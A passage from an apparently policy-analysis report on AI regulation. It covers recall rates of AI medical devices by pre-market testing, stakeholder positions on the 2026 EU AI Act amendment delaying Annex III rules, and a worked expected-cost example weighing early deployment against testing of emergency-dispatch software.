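| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

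The raw recall rate was about three times as high without a study as with one, but the difference was much smaller after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

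Part of the reduction comes from the type of device. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. The statistical method is also designed to pull weak associations towards zero. But the model also adjusts for problems that appeared after sale, which could hide a real effect. If poor testing leads to faulty output and faulty output leads to a recall, holding faulty output constant removes part of the effect of poor testing on recalls.

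Tests on recorded data would miss usage problems, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Twelve of the 31 devices with reported problems of this kind had a recall. The researchers also searched two safety databases, one American and one covering 18 European countries, and found no matching report in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Evidence from use can therefore be incomplete even in a sector with long-established reporting rules.

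Other recent work adds less evidence than it seems to because it reuses earlier data. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, uses data that Lee and colleagues collected. Comparing similar devices before and after a change in the testing rules would give better evidence that testing prevents recalls.

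### What the parties said about the 2026 amendment

The same dispute arose over the amendment to the AI Act, which delayed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months and let more companies run real-world tests.

The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), justified the delay by pointing to missing standards and to Member States late in designating authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards or other support became available, and no later than a set date. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. In the final law, the European Union gives much the same reasons for the delay and adds that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid another one. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million and said that it would not lower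 protection. It did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

Industry broadly welcomed the delay. Armangau quotes reactions from November 2025 in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, supported the postponement but wanted "bolder" action. TIC Council, which represents companies that assess compliance, said that many Member States had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities, without which assessment bodies could not start work. The consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

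Civil society groups opposed the amendment even before the Commission published it. In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 organisations warned of an attempt to dismantle digital protections in the name of technical streamlining. In April 2026, EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), from 41 organisations and experts, asked lawmakers to reject the amendment. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls the delay the most consequential change. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, argues that the Commission should have dealt with the problems through timely guidance and better-funded authorities. It also objects that the delay rewards companies for selling before the deadline.

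The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position. They acknowledged the practical difficulties but warned that postponement could affect fundamental rights, Pingen reports in the law journal eucrim. They also asked lawmakers to keep delays to a minimum, according to *Joint Opinion on the European Commission’s Proposal*, a summary by the Croatian authority AZOP.

The parties say much less about real-world testing in these statements than about dates. The Commission presented wider testing as a way to foster innovation, and ERTICO, a transport-sector partnership, lists it among the measures that lower barriers for smaller companies. EDRi counts real-world testing among the safeguards that the amendment "weakens or complicates".

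Commentators also disagree about what the delay achieved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says that the amendment only bought time. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, finds the delay defensible if the EU uses the time to build a working enforcement system.

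The Commission was right that the standards were late, but that is a better reason for delaying some duties than others. The draft standard on risk management sets no acceptable risk levels, so even a company that waits for the final version will probably have to choose its own threshold and collect its own test data. It could have started on both without the standard.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

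A simplified calculation helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose forty dispatch centres each have 1,000 cardiac arrests a year. The software will either help dispatchers recognise 100 more arrests a year at each centre or cause them to miss 30 more, because they trust it when it gives no alert. Comparison with centres that lack the software would show within six months which is true. If every centre had it, any harm would take two years to discover.

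| Plan | Recognitions forgone if the software helps | Extra arrests missed if it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Test for six months, then sell to all forty | 2,000 | 0 |
| Sell to all forty at once | 0 | 2,400 |
| Start with four, add the rest after six months | 1,800 | 60 |

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the software helps. Let *w* be the number of forgone recognitions that are as bad as one arrest missed because of the software. The expected costs are then:

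- 1,400 for testing first (0.7 × 2,000)
- 720*w* for selling at once (0.3 × 2,400*w*)
- 1,260 + 18*w* for starting with four centres (0.7 × 1,800 + 0.3 × 60*w*).

Selling at once is best if *w* is below about 1.8, starting with four centres is best if it is between 1.8 and 7.8, and testing first is best if it is higher. Each of the three positions can therefore be right about the same software, depending on *w*.

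The 70%, the size of the effects and the time it takes to discover harm are questions of fact that strongly affect the answer. If monitoring revealed the harm in three months instead of two years, selling at once would be best until *w* reached about 16. People who disagree about how well monitoring works could settle much of their dispute with better data. But no study can determine *w*, which measures how much worse it is to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one.

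The dispute over the amendment is also partly about facts and partly about who should bear risk. The factual questions are whether missing standards raise costs and whether companies will bring forward sales to avoid the rules. The second can be partly answered after December 2027 by counting launches. The question about risk is whether job applicants and borrowers should go without the Act's protection for sixteen months so that companies can avoid those costs. An impact assessment could have estimated the size of the risk, but lawmakers would still have had to decide who should bear it.

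Emergency calls are a comparatively easy case because the callers whom untested software might harm are also the ones it might help. In recruitment, a faulty CV filter saves the employer time but harms the applicants it wrongly rejects, who get nothing in return. Showing that the benefits outweigh the harms overall is therefore a weaker argument for releasing recruitment software early.
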